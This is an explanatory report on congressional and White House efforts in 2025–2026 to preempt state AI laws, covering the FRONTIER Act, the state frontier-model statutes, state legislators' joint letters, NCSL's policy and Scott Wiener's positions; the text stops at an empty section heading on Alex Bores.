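# State Legislators, the National Conference of State Legislatures and Frontier-AI Bill Authors on Federal Preemption of State AI Laws

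## The federal attempts to block state AI laws, and the state laws at stake

States have written most of the U.S. law specific to artificial intelligence. Congress has passed no general statute on how companies build, test or release AI systems. State legislatures have regulated chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes, and three states (California, New York and Illinois) have put duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump White House have tried several times to stop states from making or enforcing such laws.

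Much of the resistance has come from state legislatures. Hundreds of legislators from both parties signed joint letters to Congress. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents state legislatures in Washington, lobbied against the proposals. So did the legislators who wrote the state frontier bills, chiefly Senator Scott Wiener of California and Assemblymember Alex Bores of New York. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the proposals. One executive order is in force, and one bill is in a House committee.

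### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a federal law can displace a state one, which is called preemption. Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Conflict preemption can occur without such wording, when a company cannot obey both laws at once or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. There is no federal statute on AI safety, so a state AI law has little to conflict with, and most of the fight in Congress has therefore been over express preemption and its exact wording.

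A federal standard can be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states exceed it. Federal law on medical devices works more like a ceiling, because it bars states from adding their own safety requirements. A moratorium on state law is harsher than either, since it can block state rules without replacing them.

Most preemption statutes also contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws that stay in force. In the AI proposals, that clause usually protects generally applicable laws, such as fraud statutes, which apply to a company that swindles people with a chatbot as they would to any other swindler. AI-specific laws regulate AI systems or their developers in particular. A savings clause for generally applicable laws can therefore be long and seem generous but still leave every state frontier-AI law open to preemption.

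### The ten-year moratorium

The first and broadest attempt came in May 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year ban to their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The ban would have stopped states and localities from enforcing any law, existing or future, that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that treated AI the same way as comparable technology, and criminal penalties. The bill set no federal safety standard in exchange. The House passed it on May 22 by 215 to 214.

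In the Senate, budget bills of this kind escape the filibuster, but only for provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, and a bare ban on state laws affects neither. So Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban to require states to suspend their AI laws if they wanted certain money from the federal broadband program, known as BEAD. At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of performers' likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the whole provision.

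The 99–1 vote, which opponents of preemption constantly cite, overstates how many senators oppose preemption in principle. The Senate rejected a long ban with no federal standard attached. Cruz voted with the majority once the compromise had collapsed, and he kept seeking a national rule afterwards.

### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House framework

House leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly backed the effort, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, 2026). The leaders released no agreed text, so no one could judge the proposal's wording, duration or exceptions. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the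 defense bill was the wrong place for preemption, and Congress passed the bill without it.

Trump then acted alone through the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14365 of December 11, which has no end date. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and made states with such laws ineligible for part of the BEAD money, as far as federal law allows. It also directed other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants, and the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways their existing powers might override state rules.

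The order also called for a federal statute. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the proposed statute would not preempt state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to what the White House would ask of Congress and do not limit whom the task force may sue.

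An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's claim is hard to dispute for the president but more contestable for agencies, because an agency regulation can preempt state law where Congress has given the agency that power. The question is whether any existing statute does so for AI. The order also set a number of tasks for completion by March 11, 2026, but according to the Washington Legal Foundation, only the Justice Department met the deadline, creating its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9.

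The White House sent Congress its four-page legislative proposal on March 20, 2026. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls it "thin on details", and CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from a Georgetown University research center, describes it as a non-binding list of recommendations. The proposal asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase that would need a definition before any court could apply it. It is clearer about what would survive, which the National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists as general laws that protect children and consumers or punish fraud, state zoning powers, and rules on a state's own use of AI. PBS quotes the proposal as saying states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalize developers for third parties' unlawful use of their products.

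That first prohibition is the one that matters for frontier laws, because a law that makes a company write a safety plan for its largest model regulates AI development, while a law on hiring software regulates a use of AI. Both of the House texts that followed made roughly the same distinction between development and use.

### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft had four other sponsors from the two parties. It would prohibit states for three years from having laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that states could neither pass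 new laws of this kind nor enforce existing ones. The prohibition would not cover laws on the use or deployment of AI.

Trahan's office said the laws that would be preempted include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks. The office wrote that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

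Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal regulation in return. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire a licensed outside body to check their compliance twice a year. They would also have to report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

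This did not satisfy the groups that had fought the moratorium. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". Opposition also came from a conservative Republican, Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The industry group NetChoice generally supported the effort but disliked the audits.

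### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors brought back the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and sorts developers into tiers by size:

| Tier | Threshold over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
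| Frontier developer | None beyond having trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment |

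The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce these federal duties. At least for the verification duties, a state could not sue a developer over a violation while the federal attorney general was already suing over it, and a later federal suit would suspend the state's. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

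Under the preemption clause in Section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The savings clause preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. It also preserves laws on the use or deployment of AI, provided they put no duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. Laws protecting minors and rules on a state's own use of AI also survive.

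This is much narrower than the June draft, which covered development as a whole. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization concerned with AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But Section 9 has no end date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would restrict states permanently. Press coverage as late as December 2026 described a three-year preemption in a "Frontier AI Act", but of these two texts, only the June draft has a three-year term.

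The bill does not define the word "new" in section 9. California's existing law would survive if "new" means obligations that a state creates after enactment, but much of it might not if the word means obligations beyond those in the federal act. Trahan's office writes that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, which favors the broader reading, but a court would begin with the text and might give a sponsor's summary little weight.

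The clause also protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, whereas the federal duties fall only on developers above the 10²⁶ threshold. A state could not, for instance, require a catastrophic-risk report from the maker of a smaller but dangerous biology model, and the federal act would not require one either. There would also be a gap in time, because Section 9 has no delayed start and large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their first federal framework.

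Section 5 of the bill would also displace state law, separately from section 9. It would make a licensed verification organization immune from suit under federal and state law over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity would cover negligence claims, so here the bill would displace generally applicable state law as well as AI-specific rules.

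LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the bill was introduced on July 23, 2026, and referred the same day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. It lists no later action. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

### The state frontier laws

The state laws that these texts target grew out of a failed bill, Wiener's SB 1047. It would have made developers responsible for the safety of their largest models, including by requiring them to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty events and damage of $500 million or more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Wiener later introduced SB 53, which dropped the duty of care and the outside audits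 and relied mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after Trump's executive order, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it into a weaker version closer to California's model.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
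| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some costly modified versions | Safety protocol; means of full shutdown; reasonable care; yearly outside audit; incident reports within 72 hours | For the gravest violations, 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework; transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
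| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Safety protocol; no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; incident reports within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in SB 53 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; filings with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |

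California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act both set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They differ more in which developers must meet all their requirements. SB 53 decides this by revenue alone, so a laboratory that spends billions on training before it sells much is exempt from the framework requirement. The federal bill has a low revenue threshold and also considers spending, so it would probably cover that laboratory.

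California's law also preempts rules that cities and counties adopted from 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict.

In 2026 Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier-AI law, SB 315. Its legislature passed the bill shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls the period "an unusually active few weeks" for AI safety policy. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed Illinois, California and New York among the states that had enacted frontier oversight, with all three laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

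## What state legislators and NCSL have told Congress

Only three states have frontier-AI laws, but legislators in almost every state have worked on AI bills of some kind. By May 2025, NCSL (2025) had counted about 550 such bills that year, in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. Preemption therefore threatened the work of many legislators besides Wiener and Bores, and hundreds signed joint letters to Congress.

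### The three joint letters

| Date | What the signers opposed | Signers | States | Party | Share of all state legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 2025 | The ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | 260 | 50 | 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats, 1 independent | 3.5% |
| November 24, 2025 | Any preemption in the defense bill | 280 | 43 | 103 Republicans, 176 Democrats, 1 independent | 3.8% |
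| June 16, 2026 | The three-year preemption in the June 2026 draft | 203 | 42 | 98 Republicans, 104 Democrats, 1 independent | 2.7% |

The percentages assume about 7,400 state legislators nationwide. The November total is uncertain by about ten. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* gives more than 290 signers, but its party figures add up to 280, the same number as in MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025).

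Representative Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Senator Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader in South Dakota's Senate, led the June 2025 letter. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, Trump had praised Guffey a month earlier for his work on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sharing intimate images without consent. That made Guffey hard to dismiss as an enemy of the White House. State Senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the 2026 letter.

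Legislators also signed smaller appeals. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* mentions one from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, an open letter that 62 legislators in 32 states signed.

### How the argument changed

The moratorium offered no federal rule in exchange, so the June 2025 signers argued that states would lose time. They wrote that a freeze "would cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states". They pointed out that Congress had not acted on privacy or social media for years and could learn from what states tried. They also warned that the ban would halt laws already in force, including some that regulate more than AI. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* reports that they listed laws on consumer transparency, government purchases of AI, patients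 and artists, and called state and local governments "more nimble" than Congress and federal agencies.

The claim about speed was easy to defend because states had passed AI laws and Congress had passed very few. The claim that Congress could learn from the states has also held up fairly well, since much of the FRONTIER Act resembles California's SB 53. But that success also helps supporters of preemption, who can reply that the states have finished the experiment and Congress should now settle the rule.

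In November 2025 the signers had no bill text to criticize. They asked Congress to keep every form of preemption out of the defense bill, and argued in general terms that constituents were complaining about online harms, that scammers were using AI against older people, and that states are directly accountable to their residents.

The June 2026 draft was harder to oppose than the moratorium because its ban was shorter and narrower and came with federal duties for large developers. The signers repeated the earlier points about children, artists and state experiments, and added two more. In the text that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the signers objected that the draft would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". They also predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize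 such a provision in court" against state laws that Congress had not meant to cover.

The objection about a missing framework is wrong as written, because the draft's duties for large developers were a federal framework for catastrophic risk. Other opponents of the draft granted at least part of this. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a joint statement sent two days later, counted the draft's request for transparency from the largest developers among its worthwhile provisions.

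Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) makes a narrower objection, that Congress would override state laws before creating "comprehensive" federal protections. This is much easier to defend than the claim that Congress offered no framework at all. The signers' own examples were state laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, on AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers, and on consumer privacy, and a federal duty to plan for catastrophes does not replace any of those.

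The signers' warning about the courts is a forecast, and they cited no case or clause to support it. The kind of dispute they feared could arise if a state forbade companies to build hiring software that discriminates. The state would call this a rule about hiring, which the draft would leave alone, but a company could call it a rule about how developers train a model, which the draft would preempt. A judge would have to decide which description applied.

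The signers did not mention catastrophic risk or the three state frontier laws, although those laws were among the draft's main targets. Bores signed, but the letter is mostly about harms to children, workers, artists and consumers. It therefore gives Congress little guidance on whether states should keep their own safety rules for the most capable models.

### How much weight the letters carry

No single letter was signed by even 4% of state legislators. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* found that 51 of the 2026 signers had also signed in June 2025, so about 410 different people, or 5% to 6% of all state legislators, signed at least one of those two letters. Many of the rest may never have seen the letters, which came out twelve days after the House vote in 2025 and twelve days after the release of the draft in June 2026, so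 the lack of a signature does not show that a legislator favors preemption.

Support was also uneven across states. Of the 203 signers in 2026, 28 came from Vermont, more than from any other state. California had one, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and Wiener's name is not on the list. No one from Texas or Florida signed.

The number of Republican signers fell from 130 in June 2025 to 103 in November and 98 in June 2026. Their share of all signers fell from half to 37%, then rose to 48% because the number of Democrats dropped from 176 to 104. The November decline came as Trump was publicly demanding a single federal standard, which may have discouraged some Republicans from signing, but it could equally reflect whom the organizers managed to reach in a week.

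Still, the Republican names are the most informative part of the letters, because a Democrat risks little by opposing a Trump policy. By June 2026 the president's hostility to state AI laws was well known, yet 98 Republican legislators signed a letter opposing his position. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that one of the signers, Representative Doug Fiefia of Utah, was still debating the question with an industry representative in December.

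Five groups organized the June 2025 letter: Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode, Common Sense, the Transparency Coalition and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Moore's office acknowledges that he and Blessing organized and wrote the 2026 letter in partnership with ARI. This is common in lobbying, and legislators do not usually sign letters they disagree with, but an advocacy group helped choose the arguments.

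ARI's position is more flexible than the letters suggest. Its president, Brad Carson, said in June 2025 that there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework with it (MacKenzie, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*). He objected to the moratorium because it covered too much and offered no federal governance in return. The signers may or may not share his view, but in each letter they rejected a particular proposal without ruling out every future one. The 2026 letter also predates the FRONTIER Act by five weeks, so Congress cannot treat its 203 signers as opponents of that much narrower bill.

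### Legislators who want lighter rules

Only people who agree with a joint letter sign it, and many state legislators are wary of AI regulation. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members are mostly conservative state legislators, offers seven model policies in its *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit's stated aims include protecting consumers and children from "real harms" and removing outdated rules that impede AI adoption.

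State legislators can want light regulation without wanting Congress to impose it. A legislature can pass ALEC's model bills, or pass nothing, without Congress's help. It needs preemption only if it wants to protect its residents and companies from the effects of another state's stricter law, for instance when a developer changes a product nationwide to comply with California's law.

Obernolte, the main Republican sponsor of the June 2026 draft, served in California's Assembly before entering Congress. The letter writers cited the states' speed as a reason to leave them alone, but he saw it as a reason for Congress to hurry. StateScoop reported that he told a House committee hearing that Congress had limited time to solve the problem "before the states get too far ahead", and that he described the 2025 moratorium as a stopgap.

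### NCSL's case against preemption

The letters' signers spoke for themselves, whereas NCSL, a bipartisan organization, represents legislatures as institutions. Besides lobbying, it provides research and technical help to legislators and their staff in the states and territories.

Standing committees of legislators develop NCSL's policy positions, which are addressed to the federal government, and send them as directives and resolutions to a vote at a yearly summit. MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* explains that NCSL does not intend them as bills for members to introduce at home, whereas ALEC's model policies serve that purpose.

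NCSL opposed the moratorium within days of its appearance, telling the House Energy and Commerce Committee on May 14, 2025, that "legislative flexibility is essential" in a field whose effects on privacy, fraud, work and public safety were still changing. After Cruz tied the ban to broadband money, NCSL (2025) wrote to senators on June 24, objecting to both the ban and the financial pressure. NCSL's president, Wayne Harper, a senior Utah state senator, led that appeal and later signed the 2026 joint letter.

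When preemption returned in November, through the defense bill and plans for an executive order, NCSL's new president, Marcus Evans, and president-elect, Barry Usher, called for "partnership, not preemption" (quoted in MLex, *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation*, 2025). Eight days after Trump signed the order, NCSL joined organizations of state governments, cities, mayors and state technology officials in defending the hearings, working groups and bipartisan laws through which states had approached AI (NASCIO, *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, 2025).

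Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law, was blunter. In Route Fifty's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025), she called the order "a bunch of hot air" and said, "The president doesn't have the authority to supersede state law". She thought the states could beat the order in court, and she intended to keep legislating unless a federal law actually preempted them. That exception helps explain why the joint letters went to Congress.

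### The 2026 AI policy

NCSL's fullest statement is the AI policy its technology committee prepared for the July 2026 summit in Chicago. The committee's co-chairs, Cindy Ryu of Washington and Paul Cutler of Utah, introduced it in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026) as an amendment to the existing directive. Cutler had signed the joint letter the month before.

NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2026), a list of items that the organizers expected to pass without debate, includes the AI policy that the committee sent to the full meeting. More contentious proposals, such as a ban on the weedkiller paraquat, went into NCSL's *Debate Calendar* (2026), so the AI policy seems to have met little resistance in committee. The *Consent Calendar* lists what went to the final vote but not the result, so the policy is firm evidence only of the committee's position.

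The committee kept the core of the earlier text in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025), and added a good deal about what Congress should do:

| Subject | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Strong opposition to any attempt by Congress, federal agencies or the administration | Same |
| Federal standards | A strong baseline on which states can build | Same, plus savings clauses, transition periods and ways to coordinate with states |
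| Enforcement | No specific request | Federal money, data and expertise for state and local enforcers |
| General approach | No specific request | Rules aimed at particular risks and uses, with narrow federal baselines for high-risk uses |
| Incidents | No specific request | A voluntary national reporting system |
| Most capable models | No specific request | Mandatory reporting for models with serious security or safety risks; mandatory risk evaluations before deployment for the most advanced generative systems |

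The evaluations would look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The request is notable because the organization is defending state power, yet it asks Congress to regulate frontier models directly, before anyone can use them. The request also goes beyond the disclosure that California's SB 53 requires.

In the 2025 summit materials, Rhode Island State Senator Victoria Gu separately proposed that Congress work with state insurance regulators to encourage liability insurance for advanced AI, since such systems might cause more damage than their developers could pay for.

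Most of the 2026 policy is consistent if "baseline" means a floor. Even a federal law that only sets a floor benefits from a savings clause, because without one a company could argue that a stricter state rule obstructs the federal scheme, and a court might agree. The request for transition periods is harder to explain, because states that keep all their laws have little to transition from. NCSL may only want time for states to adjust to new federal duties, or it may also be preparing for the possibility that Congress will preempt some state laws.

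The policy is less consistent about how to regulate. NCSL asks for a "targeted, risk-based, and use-specific approach", which means rules for AI in hiring, housing or health care. A pre-deployment evaluation, however, examines what a model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it, so NCSL's request for one is open to much the same complaint that Newsom made when he vetoed SB 1047. The two approaches can coexist, with rules on use for ordinary systems and tests for a few dangerous ones, but the committee did not say which systems each would cover.

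It also did not address the question that would matter most in practice, which is whether a state like California could block a model it considers too dangerous after federal evaluators have cleared it. Under a pure floor, it could. The policy asks for evaluations in "coordination with state authority", which could mean that states get a veto, a role in the evaluations or a copy of the results. Companies would want to know which before they accepted the tests.

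NCSL opposes preemption partly out of institutional habit. In the same 2026 calendar, it also opposes federal preemption of state rules on insurance, cryptocurrency kiosks and early access to wages. Its objection to preempting AI laws is therefore weaker evidence about AI than the same objection would be from a body that usually welcomed national rules.

Yet in the internet policy that Cutler sponsored, part of its 2025 materials, NCSL opposes "blanket" preemption of state privacy laws but concedes that there may be "a need for uniformity" because data moves between states. Its AI policy contains no such concession, although AI models cross state lines just as easily.

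Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act four days before the summit opened. It would subject the most capable models to mandatory reporting and outside scrutiny, which is part of what NCSL wants. As worded, NCSL's 2026 policy would allow it to support those federal duties but require it to oppose the preemption clause in Section 9.

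## What the authors of state frontier-AI bills say

The signers of the 2026 letter did not mention catastrophic risk, and NCSL did not say whether a state could block a model that federal evaluators had cleared. Legislators who wrote frontier bills have to address the subject, because Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace the kind of law they wrote. The best known are Wiener and Bores, both Democrats. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, wrote a similar bill, which failed after the White House opposed it. All three want Congress to act on the most dangerous models, but they have said much less about what states should give up in exchange.

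### Scott Wiener's objections to preemption

In September 2025, while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, Wiener described federal attempts to block state AI laws as Trump "rewarding his funders". *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Wiener also had little faith in Washington to pass meaningful safety rules and thought states had to step in. His charge about motive is hard to test, and preemption could be good policy even if the charge were true.

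On December 11, shortly before Trump signed the executive order, Wiener led 20 California lawmakers in a letter to members of Congress. According to Government Technology's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*, they asked Congress to resist preemption and offered to help write federal AI legislation through "a partnership that respects state authority". After Trump signed, Wiener said that states had set product safety rules for decades, and that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court". Another California Democrat, Senator Jerry McNerney, was also undeterred by the order, but said he understood why state-by-state rules would burden companies.

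Wiener made a fuller argument on February 9, 2026, at State of the Net, a technology policy conference in Washington. Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* reports that he called it absurd for Congress to do nothing about AI and also forbid the states to act. He complained that the proposals were so broad that they would have blocked state laws on "deepfake revenge porn", meaning fake sexual images of real people. That example is only partly right, because the 2025 moratorium exempted criminal penalties. States could have kept prosecuting people for such images, although laws that let victims sue were at more risk.

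The complaint about congressional inaction applies to the moratorium, but the June 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act both included federal duties. Wiener also had an answer to such bills in his speech. He said SB 53 would make a "good national standard" but should not be the exclusive one, because AI is not "frozen in amber" and legislators keep learning.

The history of outside audits supports Wiener's view that the first version of a rule should not be the last. SB 1047 required them and SB 53 does not, but Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener expected they could return under California's next governor. If Congress had made SB 53 the only permitted rule that month, no state could have added them. Illinois added them within months, in what the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety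 Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* describes as the first law to require third-party safety auditors. The FRONTIER Act also requires audits of large developers, though this doesn't prove that Congress borrowed the idea from Illinois.

Wiener also said it was too soon to judge whether SB 53 was working, since it had been in force for about a month. That weakens his case for recommending the law to the whole country, and is a better reason to let states try variations than to copy California's version everywhere.

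### What SB 53 does to other governments' rules

SB 53 preempts local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so San Francisco, which Wiener represents, cannot write its own. Wiener accepted, at least within California, that one rule for this risk is better than several.

A supporter of the FRONTIER Act could say that it would override state rules just as SB 53 overrode local ones. Wiener could reply that states have their own constitutional powers, whereas cities get theirs from the state. That explains the legal difference, but not why California should be free to experiment and San Francisco should not. He could also say that California imposed real duties on developers when it overrode local rules, while the moratorium imposed none. This is a good argument against the moratorium, but not against the FRONTIER Act, which does impose duties. Against that bill, Wiener has to argue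 that the federal rule is too weak or too hard to update. He can't rely on a general principle that smaller governments should always be free to go further, because his own law is inconsistent with it.

SB 53 also has a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. This concedes very little, because the Constitution would produce the same result without the clause. The bill also lets California accept a federal standard for incident reports. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reports made under that standard need not go to California. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would also be violating state law. If the federal standard later became too weak, the state would have to withdraw its acceptance.

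This method avoids duplicate paperwork without a federal ceiling on state law. But it covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to meet California's requirements for a safety framework and transparency reports. Congress or the states could extend the method to those documents, which would partly address the industry's complaint about duplication. Companies would still depend on each state's judgment of the federal rule, and the states might disagree.

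### Wiener's plans for Congress

Scott Wiener ran for Congress in 2026, seeking the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. He told Mission Local (2026) that "in an ideal world" there would be federal AI standards. His campaign's *Tech Policy* proposes a civilian federal regulator and disclosure rules that build on SB 53. Developers would also have to publish their full model specs, which explain how they have trained a model to behave, and meet minimum safety standards that independent parties would verify. If a company repeatedly and willfully broke the standards, a court could stop its development work until it complied.

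In the same platform, Wiener calls the ten-year moratorium a "brazen giveaway" and promises to defend the states' right to govern "when Washington won't". The last phrase leaves open what he would do if Washington did govern.

Wiener won the seat in November, and his opponent, Connie Chan, conceded the day after the vote, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. The result is weak evidence of what voters think of preemption, because Chan also wanted to regulate AI. Miller (2026) reports in *Two progressives, one congressional seat* that the two had clashed over who would regulate it more aggressively.

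Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an interview that Wiener gave to MIT Technology Review hours after his victory. He wanted a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a "kill switch" requirement. He opposed broad federal preemption and said that states serve as laboratories. A new report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also alarmed him. Many readers took the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes meaningfully to its own advancement. "We need to slow this down," he said, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

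*Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by December 3 Wiener wanted to go further, with Congress acting within its first 100 days. He wanted it to block self-improving AI at least until strong safeguards exist, and to cap the computing power that companies devote to research, development and training. He wanted companies to concentrate it on consumer products and safety research instead.

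States are badly placed to do these things alone. If California capped training, a developer could train its next model in another state. So Wiener's federal program now goes well beyond what any state frontier law could achieve. This strengthens the case for federal action, but it doesn't show that states should stop legislating.

Wiener's urgency is harder to reconcile with his argument that states are laboratories. States need time to try different rules and see which work, but he told Axios' audience that the country cannot take "a year or two to figure it out". States may be more useful to him as a backup to Congress. If Congress fails to act, which his account of its record on technology suggests is likely, California can still pass another law.

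Wiener will enter the House as a freshman in a new Democratic majority. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, considers it unclear how much influence he will have. The FRONTIER Act expires with the current Congress, so Wiener will not have to vote on its preemption clause unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

### The objection about Anthropic's money

Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, supported Wiener's campaign with more than $3 million. It receives substantial funding from Anthropic, one of the companies SB 53 regulates, and Wiener's opponents criticized the group's support. According to Newsroom America, he replied that the group had backed him because he was the first American legislator to propose AI regulation and get it passed.

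The reply explains why the group liked Wiener, but the critics were worried about how the money might affect his judgment. Wiener had complained to Zeff in 2025 that the wealthiest companies could "pour endless resources" into political committees to intimidate elected officials. He said then that such pressure had never really affected his approach to policy.

The order of events suggests that he is independent of Anthropic. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Anthropic never formally supported it, although the company endorsed the milder SB 53. Since his election, he has also called for a block on self-improving AI and a cap on training, which would constrain Anthropic as much as its rivals. These proposals are some evidence of independence, though a proposal does little harm to a donor if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

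The money also connects Wiener to the campaign that produced the legislators' letters, because Brad Carson founded the Public First network and his group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped write the 2026 letter.

### Alex Bores

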